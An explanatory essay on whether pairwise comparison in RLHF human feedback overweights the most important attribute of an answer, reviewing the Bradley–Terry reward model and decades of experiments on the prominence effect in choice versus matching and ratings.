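# Does pairwise choice overweight the most important attribute in human feedback?

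## What do pairwise labels record, and what does the prominence effect predict about them?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI assistants on people's judgments of their answers. Developers use it for qualities that no formula can measure, such as whether an explanation is clear or a refusal is reasonable. Usually a paid annotator reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Less often, the annotator reads a single answer and scores it.

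Experiments since 1975 have found that people's preferences can depend on how they are asked. People who choose between two options give more weight to the attribute they consider most important than people who adjust one option until the two are equally good. Psychologists call this the prominence effect. If it carries over to AI feedback, assistants trained on comparisons learn from labels that favour one quality, perhaps accuracy or harmlessness, at the expense of the others. No published study seems to have measured the effect directly in AI feedback. Researchers can only infer it from experiments on other choices, such as jobs and public programmes, and from data on AI answers collected for other reasons.

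### From two answers to a trained assistant

Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with blood pressure tablets. Answer A is one dense paragraph. It explains that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and make some of the tablets less effective, and it refers the user to a pharmacist. Answer B is short and easy to follow but leaves out the interaction. The annotator picks A.

Each comparison adds one row to the dataset, containing the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. The row does not record why the annotator preferred the chosen answer, which may have been for its accuracy, its length or a general impression of seriousness. The label also does not mean that the chosen answer is good. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, that it only has to beat the answer shown beside it, and both may be wrong. Some interfaces also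 ask how much better the chosen answer is. A common scale has five points, running from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and Anthropic's early work on its assistant Claude used eight points, which rules out ties. In that work, as in others, the developers still reduced the grades to a binary signal before training.

Developers next fit a reward model to many of these rows so that it can score any answer. The assistant then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) sets out the standard version, which also includes a penalty that grows as the assistant drifts from its starting point. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the separate reward model and trains the assistant directly on the pairs. With either method, the assistant learns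 about people's preferences from their picks.

### One number for many qualities

To get from picks to numbers, developers mostly use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. It turns the difference between two scores into the probability that one answer wins:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the rewards of the two answers and $e$ is about 2.718. If the rewards are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being chosen. If one reward is higher by 1, that answer has a 73% chance, and if it is higher by 2, an 88% chance. These chances depend only on the difference between the rewards, so adding ten to both doesn't change them.

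Fitting the model means finding rewards that make the annotators' picks probable. For each pair, the training penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the chosen answer. If the annotator picked A, the penalty is about 0.13 when the model's reward for A is 2 higher than for B, and about 2.13 when it is 2 lower. In the second case, training raises A's reward and lowers B's.

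The formula assigns each answer a single number. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert says this number has to combine helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste, as well as the effects of the annotator's culture, the interface and the framing of the comparison. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the formula's assumptions. Preferences must be transitive (if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C), a single scalar reward must determine them, only the difference in reward may affect the probability of preferring one answer to the other, and pairs must be independent, with no effects of individual annotators. Real data often violate these assumptions. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) also treats the single reward as a strong restriction on the form preferences can take.

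*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, reads the model more loosely, as a local approximation rather than a claim that human values are literally one number. On this reading, the reward stands for whatever aspects of the answer the annotator was using. This seems the better way to read the formula, but the worry about prominence remains. If comparing two answers changes which aspects annotators use, or how much weight they give each, then the reward changes too, and the change can't be detected from the fitted numbers.

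### Scoring one answer at a time

The alternative is to show answers A and B separately and ask annotators to score each from 1 to 5. The answer with the higher score counts as preferred.

Such scores are often turned into pairs anyway. Lambert describes a simple recipe, which the dataset UltraFeedback follows, that pairs the highest-rated answer to a prompt with a randomly drawn lower-rated one. The resulting file looks just like a file of comparisons, although nobody compared the answers. A psychological effect of how the question is asked depends on the annotator's task, not on the file format.

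Each format also has practical drawbacks. *Think Before You Score* (2026), a paper on reward models for image generation, notes that a sound comparison should give the same result when the two candidates swap places, but comparisons do not always do so. Comparing every pair also takes many more judgments than scoring, since 16 answers to one prompt need 16 scores but 120 comparisons. The paper's solution is to combine the formats. Its reward model learns partly from pairwise preferences but scores outputs one at a time when it trains the generator. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives the usual argument for pairs, that people can often compare outputs more easily and reliably than they can assign a number.

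### How common pairwise comparison still is

Pairwise comparison remains the normal way to train on preferences in 2026. According to Lambert's lecture, almost everyone trains on pairwise rankings and keeps ratings as supplementary data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026) attributes the continued use of pairs to their simplicity and their fit with statistical models of choice. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic lists "preference selection" among its crowd workers' tasks but does not give the format or the amount.

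Human labels often affect the final training run only indirectly, though, through a reward model. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), an open model, NVIDIA trained a reward model on data that include human preferences. This reward model reads two answers together, writes out the strengths and weaknesses of both, gives each a helpfulness score from 1 to 5, and then ranks the pair on a scale from 1 to 6. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses a reward model of this kind to compare every pair of answers that the assistant produces for a prompt. *Rufus-Air* (2026) uses no new human labels and takes its rewards from an existing open reward model. Lambert says that nobody outside the companies knows the balance of human and AI preference data behind the latest models.

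The RLHF Book, Lambert's textbook, describes preference training as one part of a process that also includes instruction tuning, which teaches the assistant to follow requests, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics. In this account, preference training mostly shapes style and captures subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. So if comparisons overweight the most important attribute, the effect would matter most where no automatic check exists.

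### What the prominence effect is

The experiments behind the effect concern ordinary decisions, and one such decision can illustrate the terms. A renter is choosing between a flat that is 10 minutes from work and costs 1,100 euros a month, and a cheaper one that is 45 minutes away. Travel time and rent are attributes, meaning ways in which the options differ. If the renter cares more about travel time, it is the primary attribute and rent is the secondary one.

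A researcher can find out which flat the renter prefers in several ways. In pairwise choice, the renter sees both flats and picks one. In rating, the renter gives each flat a score, say from 1 to 7. In matching, the researcher leaves one value blank, here the rent of the distant flat, and the renter fills in the amount that would make the two flats equally good.

If the renter writes 900 euros, then the distant flat should be the better deal at 850, and the renter should choose it. This expectation rests on procedure invariance, the assumption that equivalent ways of asking reveal the same order of preference. Most people expect this of height too: the same child should turn out taller whether two children stand back to back or are each measured against a door frame.

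For preferences, the assumption fails in a consistent direction, with the primary attribute weighing more in choice than in matching. People therefore choose the option that is better on the primary attribute more often than their own matching answers imply, as the renter would by taking the nearby flat after all. *The prominence effect in health-care priority setting* (Persson, Erlandsson and colleagues, 2022) started from the hypothesis that health would outweigh cost when people chose between treatments, even if they had judged those treatments equally good.

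### The prediction for AI feedback

If the prominence effect applies to AI answers, raters should favour the answer that is better on the most important attribute more often when they compare two answers than when they score the same answers.

In the ibuprofen example, a small shift in the weight given to clarity would be enough to reverse the preference. Say A deserves 8 points for accuracy and 4 for clarity, and B deserves 6 and 7. If a point of clarity counts half as much as a point of accuracy, A wins by 10 to 9.5. If it counts four fifths as much, B wins by 11.6 to 11.2. The two answers tie when it counts two thirds as much. An annotator who gives clarity slightly less than that weight when comparing and slightly more when scoring will prefer A in the comparison and score B higher, even if their view of how accurate and clear each answer is stays the same.

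Only pairs with this kind of conflict can test the prediction. If one answer is both more accurate and clearer, it comes out ahead under any sensible weights, so the two methods should agree. A test also needs a rule for ties, because coarse scales produce many of them.

### Ratings are not matching

The classic experiments compared choice with matching. In a matching task, an annotator would state how clear answer B would have to be to make up for its omissions. Annotators aren't asked to do this. They give scores, which is a different task, so the size of the effect between choice and matching can't simply be used as an estimate of the difference between comparisons and scores.

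Fischer and Hawkins (1993), in *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, had people express preferences between pairs of options with two attributes, such as price and quality. People favored the option that was better on the more important attribute most when they chose between the options or judged how strongly they preferred one, and least when they matched options or named an equivalent sum of money. Ratings fell in between. If that pattern holds for AI answers, pairwise choices should favor the more important attribute more than ratings do, but the gap should be smaller than the one between choice and matching. Graded comparisons, such as "A is much better", would presumably give results like those of plain choices, since they ask for strength of preference.

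Montgomery, Gärling and colleagues (1990), in *Preference Judgments and Choice*, compared choices with ratings, which is closer to the AI case. They gave 80 psychology students eight pairs of options, such as two temporary jobs that differed in pay and length. One group chose between the options, another rated both from 0 to 100 on the same page, and a third rated them on separate pages with seven pages in between. A response scored 1 if it favoured the option that was better on the primary attribute, 0 if it favoured the other, and 0.5 for a tie. Over the seven usable problems, the average scores were .70 for choice, .60 for side-by-side ratings and .53 for separate ratings. Choice differed clearly from separate ratings (p = 0.003), but its difference from side-by-side ratings was borderline (p = 0.053).

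Part of the drop may be noise, because haphazard ratings would also pull an average toward .50. Noise is unlikely to explain all of it, because in four of the seven problems the average was above .50 for choice and below .50 for separate ratings. However, the groups were small, and only one problem showed a significant difference by itself. For AI feedback, how the answers are shown may matter as much as the scale. Scores given with both answers in view, as in the Nemotron reward model, may resemble choices more than scores given to one answer alone do.

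### Important, or merely eye-catching

"Prominent" has two meanings, which the research literature has not always distinguished. The abstract of *Goal-Based Construction of Preferences* (*Management Science*) defines the prominent attribute as the "most important or salient" one. Importance is how much people say an attribute matters when they think about it, while salience is how readily it catches the eye, whether or not anyone thinks it important. In *Salience*, Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2021) describe this kind of attention as "bottom up". A stimulus draws it by contrasting with its surroundings or by being surprising, and it can distract people from the attributes relevant to their goals.

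Researchers can also be wrong about which attribute people consider important. In one of their eight problems, Montgomery and colleagues assumed that a hungry person choosing a restaurant would care most about portion size. About 85% of the students who made the choice picked the tastier food instead, so the problem could not test the hypothesis.

The two meanings of prominence, importance and salience, lead to different expectations for AI answers. Annotators may well consider accuracy the most important quality, but checking it takes work, while length and formatting are visible at a glance. Lambert lists verbosity and formatting habits among the biases that get into preference data. If importance drives the effect, comparisons should favour the more accurate answer more strongly than scores do. If salience drives it, they may favour the longer or more heavily formatted answer, even when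 it is less accurate. A dataset in which comparisons reward length more than scores do would be evidence for salience. It would support the prominence effect itself only if annotators also considered length the most important quality.

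## What happened when people chose between options and when they matched them?

In *Consistency of Choice Between Equally-Valued Alternatives*, Slovic (1974) tested the prediction that people choosing between two options they find equally good will take the one that is better on the more important attribute. Most theories of choice in the early 1970s implied that they would pick at random. The technical report, which became a journal article in 1975, describes four experiments that began research on the prominence effect.

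### Choosing between options already matched

In the largest experiment, 101 students at the University of Oregon matched ten pairs of options. One pair was two gift packages, each containing cash and a book of coupons. A student might see $10 with coupons worth $32 next to $20 with coupons of unknown value, and fill in the value that made the packages equally attractive. Later in the session, the students chose between the packages they had just equated. A week later, they divided 100 points between the two attributes of each pair to show each one's importance, then chose again.

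On average, 78% of the first choices went to the option that was better on the attribute the student considered more important. The share ranged from 64% for a pair of athletes, who differed in chin-ups and sit-ups, to 88% for the gift packages. It tended to be higher when students thought the attributes differed more in importance, though ten pairs is a small sample for judging a trend.

The students rated importance only after their first choices, so some may have fitted the ratings to the choices. A smaller experiment with 41 students at the University of Michigan avoids this problem by relying on a separate pilot group, in which 12 of 14 people said that batting average mattered more than home runs. The 41 students matched two baseball players who differed in these two statistics. Three weeks later, and again a week after that, they ranked four players, including the two they had matched.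 Of the 41, 22 ranked the player with the better batting average above the other matched player both times, 6 ranked that player below both times, and 13 switched. If the students had ranked the two at random, the expected numbers would have been about 10, 10 and 21.

People may make mistakes when they fill in blanks, so Slovic also tried another way of finding equally good options. Fourteen smokers learned to draw curves through combinations of cigarettes and money that they valued equally, and part of their pay depended on the curves. Two or three days later, they chose between combinations on their own curves. Slovic dropped five smokers whose curves depended heavily on the starting combination. Of the other nine, five reliably chose the combination with more money, as predicted, one reliably chose the one with more cigarettes, and three had no clear preference. This is much weaker support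 than the ten pairs gave.

### Is it only a way of breaking ties?

In all these experiments, people who judged two options equal still had to pick one, and choosing the option that was better on the more important attribute was an easy way to do so. Someone could weigh the attributes the same way in both tasks, use this rule only to break ties, and still produce these results. Slovic recognized this weakness and admitted that a broader effect on choice was speculation beyond the data.

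The fourth experiment is the clearest example of tie-breaking. Eleven employees of the Oregon Research Institute imagined hiring one of two typists. One typist was faster and the other produced better-looking work, and the employees were told that these advantages exactly cancelled out. Ten of the eleven picked the typist with the better-looking work. Slovic then interviewed six more employees. Five made the same choice, and one suggested tossing a coin.

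Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988), in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, compared separate groups to find out whether the effect extends beyond ties. One group chose between two complete options, while another saw the same options with one value missing and filled it in to make the options equally attractive. The choice group had not equated the options beforehand, so there was no reason to expect a tie.

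One of their problems asked people to imagine hiring a production engineer. The instructions stated that technical knowledge mattered more than human relations, and the two candidates had these scores:

| Candidate | Technical knowledge | Human relations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X | 86 | 76 |
| Y | 78 | 91 |

In the choice group, 65% picked X, who is better on the primary attribute.

The matching group saw the same table with one number missing, such as X's 76 in human relations, and filled in the value that would make the two options equally good. A participant who wrote 80 must consider the real X worse than Y, because X scores only 76, and ought to choose Y. An answer of 70 would imply the opposite. Only 34% of the answers implied a preference for X.

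If preferences add up the two scores with fixed weights, the answer also shows how much a point of human relations is worth in points of technical knowledge. X leads by 8 points in technical knowledge. Someone who writes 80 thinks an 11-point deficit in human relations (91 minus 80) cancels this lead, so a point of human relations is worth 8/11, or about 0.73, of a point of technical knowledge. X's actual deficit is 15 points, so the candidates tie if a point of human relations is worth 8/15, or about 0.53. Most people who matched valued it above 0.53, but most people who chose acted as if it were worth less.

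A tie-breaking rule is unlikely to explain this difference. If both groups weighed the scores in the same way, at least 31% of people would have to consider X and Y exactly tied, and all of them would have to break the tie in favour of X. A looser rule that people apply whenever two options seem close is harder to rule out. But such a rule would itself change how much the attributes count in choice, and it could affect AI feedback whenever annotators compare answers of similar quality.

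### Six problems

Tversky and colleagues made the same comparison for six problems. Each percentage is the share of responses that favoured the option that was better on the primary attribute.

| Problem | Choice | Matching | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Production engineer | 65% | 34% | 31 |
| Hiring an agent | 65% | 38% | 27 |
| Road accidents | 68% | 4% | 64 |
| Pollution | 48% | 12% | 36 |
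| Benefit plans | 59% | 46% | 13 |
| Coupons | 66% | 11% | 55 |
| Average | 62% | 24% | 38 |

The primary attribute did better in choice every time, but the size of the gap varied a great deal, from 13 points to 64.

Tversky and colleagues also used two tasks that lay between choosing and matching. On average, the share of responses favouring the primary attribute fell from 62% in plain choice to 48% and 30% in the two intermediate tasks, and to 24% in plain matching. This suggests that several features of the tasks contribute to the gap, not just writing a number in a blank. When people gave inconsistent answers, 86% of the inconsistencies favoured the primary attribute in choice, as predicted.

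### How much could random answers explain?

Some people may choose without much thought, and random choices move the result towards 50%. If few people favour the primary attribute in matching, random choices alone would raise its share in choice.

Coin tossing could explain the result of the pollution problem. According to *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018), which retells the experiment, 48% of 104 people favoured the option with less pollution when they chose, against 12% of 170 people who matched. If everyone's real preferences were those in the matching group, about 95% of the choosers would have had to toss a coin to raise 12% to 48%, because (48 − 12)/(50 − 12) is 0.95. That is hard to believe, but not impossible. Coin tosses can't fully explain the other five problems, because they can raise a minority only to 50%, and a clear majority of choosers favoured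 the option that was better on the primary attribute.

A more realistic version of the noise explanation fits the results better. People probably choose more erratically when two options seem nearly equal to them. Suppose that those who favour the primary attribute feel strongly and always choose accordingly, while everyone else is almost indifferent and chooses at random. In the engineer problem, 34% would then pick X out of conviction and half of the other 66% would pick it by chance. The total is 67%, slightly more than the 65% who actually picked X. A reversed majority therefore doesn't by itself rule out noise, and random choosing could explain the results in four of the six problems. In the other two, even these generous assumptions allow at most 52% to choose the option favoured by the primary attribute for road accidents and about 56% for coupons, but the actual figures were 68% and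 66%. If the matching answers are sound, random choosing can't fully explain those two results.

The finding that 86% of inconsistencies ran in the predicted direction is weaker evidence for a prominence effect than it looks, because random slips also produce more inconsistencies in one direction when most people share a preference. If 90 people out of 100 prefer the option that is better on the secondary attribute, 10 prefer the other, and one in five people in each group chooses the wrong option by mistake, then 18 people will wrongly favour the primary attribute and 2 will wrongly favour the secondary one. In that case, 90% of the inconsistencies would run in the predicted direction without any prominence effect.

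Asking people the same question twice is a better way to measure noise. Birnbaum and Bahra (2012) did this with choices between gambles in *Separating response variability from structural inconsistency*. They assumed that a person's real preference stays the same within one block of questions, so if the answer to a repeated question changed, one of the answers was a slip. After correcting for slips, they still found that most people systematically broke the basic rule that you should choose a gamble with better chances throughout.

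A rough calculation of this kind is possible for the prominence effect because Slovic retested the students a week later, and 80% of their choices were the same. If each choice has a probability $e$ of being a slip, two choices agree with probability $1 - 2e(1 - e)$, which is 0.80 when $e$ is about 0.11. Removing slips at this rate would raise the share of choices favoring the primary attribute from 78% to about 86%. The estimate is uncertain because some students may have remembered their first choice and others may have changed their minds, but it suggests that noise weakened the effect rather than created it.

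### Later comparisons of separate groups

Fischer and Hawkins (1993) and the three studies in *Goal-Based Construction of Preferences* (1999) also found a gap between choice and matching. The closest recent repeat of the 1988 experiment seems to be by Maaravi and Heller (2021), in *Studying the prominence effect amid the COVID-19 crisis*. They rewrote the road-accident problem as a choice between two programmes against COVID-19 and gave it to 420 British adults in April 2020. In their version, a small town expected 600 deaths. Programme X would reduce deaths to 500 for £55 million, and programme Y to 570 for £12 million. Some participants imagined working for the treasury, some imagined working for the health ministry, and the rest had no role.

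Among people without a role, 47% chose programme X. In the matching task, 98% considered £55 million too much for it, so only about 2% favoured it. This 45-point gap is smaller than the original 64 points but still large. Because X did not win a majority in choice, this result alone could come from widespread random choosing. The treasury group's choices are evidence against that, because only 31% chose X, significantly fewer than half, and people choosing at random wouldn't respond to a role in this way. That 31% is still well above the 5% of the treasury group who favoured X in matching.

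The design of the matching task may have widened the gap. Participants had to say whether £55 million was the right number before they typed a cost, and that question may have prompted them to reject it.

In *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, Lemli and Landy (2025) asked people to judge programmes for treating cancer patients. One programme would save more patients and the other would spare them more suffering. People gave survival more weight when they matched the programmes than when they chose between them, whether separate groups did the two tasks or the same people did both. This is the opposite of the prominence effect if survival is the primary attribute, but consistent with it if relief from suffering is primary. Lemli and Landy think a case can be made for either, so without a separate measure of importance, their finding can't count for or against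 the effect.

They also note that in earlier studies matching tended to favour numerical attributes, such as prices, while choice tended to favour qualities that people respond to emotionally. In many experiments, the numerical attribute was also the secondary one, so either its format or its lower importance could explain why it counted for less in choice. The production-engineer problem distinguishes between these explanations because both attributes were scores on a scale. Technical knowledge, the more important attribute, still counted for more in choice than in matching.

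### Treatments that people had called equally good

Persson and colleagues used the original design, in which the same people first match and then choose, with a far larger sample of 1,217 Swedish adults. Participants considered two medical decisions. In the first, around 1,000 cancer patients needed treatment. One treatment cost 1 million kronor per patient and killed 1% of patients immediately. The other killed nobody, and participants filled in the cost that would make the two equally attractive. In the second, the cheaper treatment for a slipped disc left 2% of patients paralysed and the alternative left nobody paralysed. After some unrelated questions, participants saw both decisions again, with their own costs filled in, and chose a treatment in each.

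Respondents chose the safer treatment 90% of the time in the cancer case and 94% in the other, or 92% overall. Persson and colleagues repeated the survey with members of an international society for priority setting in health care, most of whom had worked on such decisions as researchers, policymakers or clinicians. These experts chose the safer treatment in 84% of cases, so the effect was still large among them. Their share was statistically significantly lower than the Swedish public's, but the two groups also differed in nationality and education, so experience may not be the reason.

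These percentages leave out many people. Only 660 of the 1,217 Swedes gave a usable answer in the cancer case, and 844 in the other case. The rest wrote a cost for the safer treatment that was no higher than the cost of the risky one. Persson and colleagues had decided in advance to exclude such answers. This makes sense, because a treatment that is safer and no more expensive is better overall, so choosing it doesn't show how people weight safety against cost. Persson and colleagues suspect that most of these participants were protesting against putting a price on lives. But similar feelings may have affected the people who remained. Someone who reluctantly added a token sum to the cost of the risky treatment would count as valuing the two treatments equally, and would then naturally choose the safer one.

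The safer treatment also removed the risk completely, which people find especially attractive. Persson and colleagues accept that the effect might be smaller for a choice between risks of 1% and 2%. The tie-breaking objection also returns, because everyone chose at their own point of indifference. The experiment therefore shows how many people lean towards safety but not how strongly. A person who wrote 1.5 million kronor might switch at 1.51 million, or might still prefer the safer treatment at 3 million.

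The same objection applies to *Moral preferences in helping dilemmas expressed by matching and forced choice* (Erlandsson, Lindkvist and colleagues, 2020). Participants matched medical projects, for example by stating how many adults a project would have to treat to be as good as one that treats 100 children. Later they chose between the projects they had matched. They were told to choose randomly if they found both equally attractive, and participants in the second study were given a random number generator. Few seem to have chosen randomly. Among people who had valued children more highly in matching, 73% in a Swedish study and 83% in an American one chose the project that helped fewer children over the one that helped more adults.

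Results were similar for projects that put existing patients before future ones and compatriots before foreigners, but two other dilemmas did not fit this pattern. In the Swedish study, participants who had given extra weight to patients who had partly caused their own disease did not then favour those patients when choosing. In the American study, participants showed no preference for a project that would save patients from certain death, although the Swedish participants had clearly favoured it.

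The clearest sign of tie-breaking comes from a dilemma about treating women or men. In matching, 88% of the Swedes and 95% of the Americans valued the two equally. When these people had to choose between treating 100 women and treating 100 men, more than 80% chose the women. They gave up nothing by doing so, and Lemli and Landy point out that such choices may only be a way to break ties. Counting this as a prominence effect is also somewhat circular, because Erlandsson and colleagues infer which attribute is prominent from the choices themselves.

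### Errors in matching and the "true" preference

The number that people write in the blank may not match what they really think, although we have assumed so far that it does. Erlandsson and colleagues suggest that people start from the number beside the blank and don't move far enough away from it, which is known as anchoring.

The COVID-19 study seems to contain an example. When the programme that saved 30 lives cost £12 million, participants without a role wrote an average cost of about £16.2 million for the one that saved 100. Taken literally, their answers imply that they valued the 70 additional lives at £4.2 million, or £60,000 each. The people who chose programme X at £55 million acted as if those lives were worth at least £614,000 each. It seems more likely that the people who matched stayed close to the £12 million they were shown than that they valued lives so little.

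Anchoring can exaggerate the prominence effect or hide it, depending on which value is missing. If the cost of the better programme is missing, people who stay close to the other programme's lower cost seem to care a lot about money, the secondary attribute. If the missing value is on the primary attribute, anchoring has the opposite effect. Suppose X needs a technical score of 90 to match Y overall, but a participant stays too close to Y's technical score of 78 and writes 82. X's real score of 86 is above 82, so the answer counts in favour of X, the candidate who is better on the primary attribute.

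Maaravi and Heller report that the 1988 experiments found the prominence effect whichever attribute was missing. Anchoring alone would not produce that result. The newer studies don't have this check. Maaravi and Heller left only costs blank, as did Persson and colleagues. Erlandsson and colleagues always had people fill in a number, such as how many patients a project would treat, and never an attribute like age or nationality. The very high percentages in these newer studies may therefore be partly due to anchoring.

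Maaravi and Heller advise policymakers to match options instead of choosing between them, because they think choice distorts preferences and matching corrects the distortion. Inconsistent answers can't establish that matching reveals a person's true preference. In follow-up interviews by Tversky and colleagues, 21 of 32 people were inconsistent between the two tasks, so the conflict is common. But when a person fills in 80 and then hires X, either answer could be the mistake.

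One typist whom Slovic interviewed conceded that greater speed could make up for lower quality, yet still chose quality. The typist rejected a coin toss and expected to feel more comfortable with choosing quality in the long run. A matching answer would not obviously have represented this person better. People may also have no settled preference, which is one reason *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* considers models in which they do not rank every pair of options. Similarly, if annotators favoured accuracy when they compared AI answers and clarity when they matched them, developers could not tell from the disagreement alone which judgment to train on.

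## Why does the task change the weights, and where do ratings fall?

Tversky and colleagues described the difference between choice and matching with a contingent weighting model. In this model people still add up an option's attributes, but the weights depend on the task. For an option with two attributes, the value is

$$V = x + \theta y$$

where $x$ is the score on the primary attribute, $y$ is the score on the secondary attribute, and $\theta$ is the relative weight of the secondary attribute. If $\theta$ were the same in every task, every task would give the same order of preference and procedure invariance would hold. The prominence effect means that $\theta$ is smaller when people choose than when they match.

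### Estimating the change in weight

We can estimate the change using the two production engineers. They tie when $\theta$ is 8/15, or about 0.53, and X comes out ahead when $\theta$ is lower. A matching answer gives a value for a person's $\theta$. Someone who fills in 78 for X's human relations accepts a 13-point deficit there in return for the 8-point lead, so their $\theta$ is 8/13, or about 0.62. A choice shows only whether $\theta$ is above or below 0.53.

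Suppose that choosing multiplies everyone's $\theta$ by the same number, the weight ratio, which is $\theta$ in choice divided by $\theta$ in matching. With a ratio of 0.82, the person who wrote 78 has a $\theta$ of about 0.50 when choosing and picks X, although they favoured Y when matching. For someone who wrote 80, $\theta$ falls from 0.73 to 0.60, and they prefer Y in both tasks.

The ratio can then be worked out from the share of people who chose X, which was 65%. If 65% of the matching answers implied a $\theta$ below 0.65, a ratio of 0.53/0.65, or 0.82, would produce this share. The calculation therefore needs to know how the matching answers were spread out, as well as the two percentages. For the six problems in the 1988 paper, the estimated ratios were:

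| Problem | Gap between choice and matching, in points | Weight ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Production engineer | 31 | 0.82 |
| Hiring an agent | 27 | 0.72 |
| Road accidents | 64 | 0.19 |
| Pollution | 36 | 0.45 |
| Benefit plans | 13 | 0.86 |
| Coupons | 55 | 0.57 |

All six are below 1, but they vary too much to use any one of them as an estimate for AI feedback.

The gap in percentage points is a poor guide to the change in weight, because the number of people who switch depends on how many were close to a tie. The gap was larger for coupons than for pollution, yet the weights changed less. For the engineers, an 18% cut in $\theta$ accompanied a shift of 31 points. If annotators mostly compare answers of similar quality, a small change in weights could likewise change many labels.

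### A rule that is easy to defend

The model describes the change in weights but doesn't explain it. One explanation goes back to Slovic's first experiments. A person who has to pick one of two good options faces a conflict, and choosing the one that is better on the most important attribute resolves it with a reason that is easy to give to others.

If some people follow this rule strictly, the model is wrong to assume that everyone shifts their weights a little. Suppose that 47% of those who chose an engineer looked only at technical knowledge, and that everyone else weighed the scores as people did in matching. X would then get 47% plus 34% of the remaining 53%, which is again 65%. Both accounts fit these percentages, but they would have different consequences for AI training. A modest change in weights reverses only close comparisons, whereas an annotator who looks only at accuracy would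 pick a slightly more accurate answer even if it were almost unreadable.

*Structure Compatibility and Restructuring in Judgment and Choice* (Selart, 1996) provides some evidence from experiments. Forty students first matched medical treatments that differed in effectiveness and pain relief, both on a scale from 0 to 100. On average, a point of effectiveness was worth 1.89 points of pain relief. New groups of students then chose between treatments or rated them from 0 to 100. In one pair, treatment A had 41 for effectiveness and 36 for pain relief, and treatment B had 36 and 46. B's lead in pain relief was twice A's lead in effectiveness, so by the first group's matches B should have been slightly better, but the new groups tended to favour A.

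A later experiment in the series raised B's pain relief to 50, making its lead 2.8 times as large as A's. Students asked to choose no longer favoured A. If they had only been following the rule, the extra 4 points would have made no difference, so most of them were probably weighing both attributes. The comparison is imperfect because students in the later experiment also had to imagine they were physicians.

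Selart tested the role of justification more directly. Half the students had to explain their answers and learned that these would go into a booklet for class discussion. The other half learned that theirs would stay confidential. If people favour the primary attribute because it is easy to defend, having to defend an answer should strengthen the effect. In three experiments with 168 students in total, having to justify answers made no reliable difference. Selart concedes that the manipulations may have been too weak, and students can't have had much at stake in a class discussion of hypothetical treatments.

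If the need for a defensible reason drives the effect, it should be weak or absent in ratings, because someone who scores each answer never has to say why one is better than the other.

### Changing how good the options look

Montgomery has proposed a related explanation, which psychologists call restructuring, in which people facing a choice convince themselves that one option is clearly better. They exaggerate the difference on the most important attribute and play down the difference on the other.

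In the 1990 experiment with choices and two kinds of ratings, students also judged how good or bad each attribute value (such as a given salary) was. *Preference Reversals in Judgment and Choice* (Selart, 1994), a dissertation that summarises the study, reports that the two values of the primary attribute seemed further apart to students who chose or rated the options side by side than to students who rated them on separate pages. When the analysis took these judgments into account, the type of task no longer reliably predicted which option a student preferred.

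This affects how we interpret $\theta$, because a person may give accuracy the same weight in both tasks but see a bigger difference in accuracy when two answers are side by side. The resulting labels would look the same as if the weight had changed. To tell these apart, a researcher has to ask people how good each answer is on each attribute, as well as which answer they prefer.

Restructuring should occur mainly in choice, so this account also implies that the prominence effect should largely disappear in ratings. In later experiments, described below, it did not.

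### Responses that fit the attribute

Tversky and colleagues preferred an explanation now called strategy compatibility. Choosing requires a qualitative response, this option or that one, which encourages people to use a qualitative reason, such as superiority on the main attribute. Matching requires a number, which encourages people to trade one amount against another. Ratings are also numbers, so the explanation implies that they should resemble matching more than choice does.

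Fischer and Hawkins interpreted their results as a difference between qualitative and quantitative tasks. Their finding that ratings fell between choice and matching fits this interpretation fairly well. Strength-of-preference judgments fit it less well. They are quantitative, since people state how much better one option is, yet they favoured the primary attribute as choices did.

Strategy compatibility concerns how people reason. A second kind, scale compatibility, means that an attribute counts for more when people answer in its units. Slovic, Griffin and Tversky demonstrated this in *Compatibility Effects in Judgment and Choice* with a task that didn't involve preferences. They showed 77 students the previous year's market value of twelve large companies, in dollars, and each company's rank by profit. Half predicted the next market value in dollars, and half predicted each company's rank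 by market value. The dollar figure received 64% of the weight in the dollar predictions and only 32% in the rank predictions. When one company had the higher market value and another had the better profit rank, the dollar group put the company with the higher market value ahead 72% of the time, while the rank group did so 39% of the time.

Anchoring probably explains part of this, because a student can start from the dollar figure and adjust it. But Slovic and colleagues found a smaller effect where there was no number to adjust. They showed 78 students pairs of imaginary students, one with a higher letter grade in one course and the other with a higher class rank in another. The participants picked the one with the better grade 56% of the time when asked who would get the higher grade in history, and 49% of the time when asked who would get the higher rank.

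Scale compatibility can also explain part of the best-known preference reversal, which involves two bets. One offers a 35 in 36 chance to win $4, and the other offers an 11 in 36 chance to win $16. In an experiment with 200 people, 80% chose the safer bet, but only 29% put a higher price on it. A price is in dollars, like the prize, so people who set one focus more on the prize. Researchers have also found such reversals in a Las Vegas casino.

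The same experiment also had people match the bets by filling in a missing probability or a missing prize. Averaged over twelve pairs, the share of responses that favoured the safer bet was 76% in choice, 73% when people filled in probabilities, 49% when they filled in prizes and 37% when they set prices. The 24-point difference between the two matching tasks confirms the worry that matching answers depend on which value is missing.

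Units alone don't explain the high figure for choice. A choice isn't expressed in dollars or probabilities, so if units were the only influence, the figure for choice would fall between those for the two kinds of matching. Slovic and colleagues concluded that the prominence effect also contributed, and that people treat probability as the more important attribute of a bet. Averaging the two kinds of matching, a crude way to remove the influence of the units, gives 61%, which is 15 points below the figure for choice.

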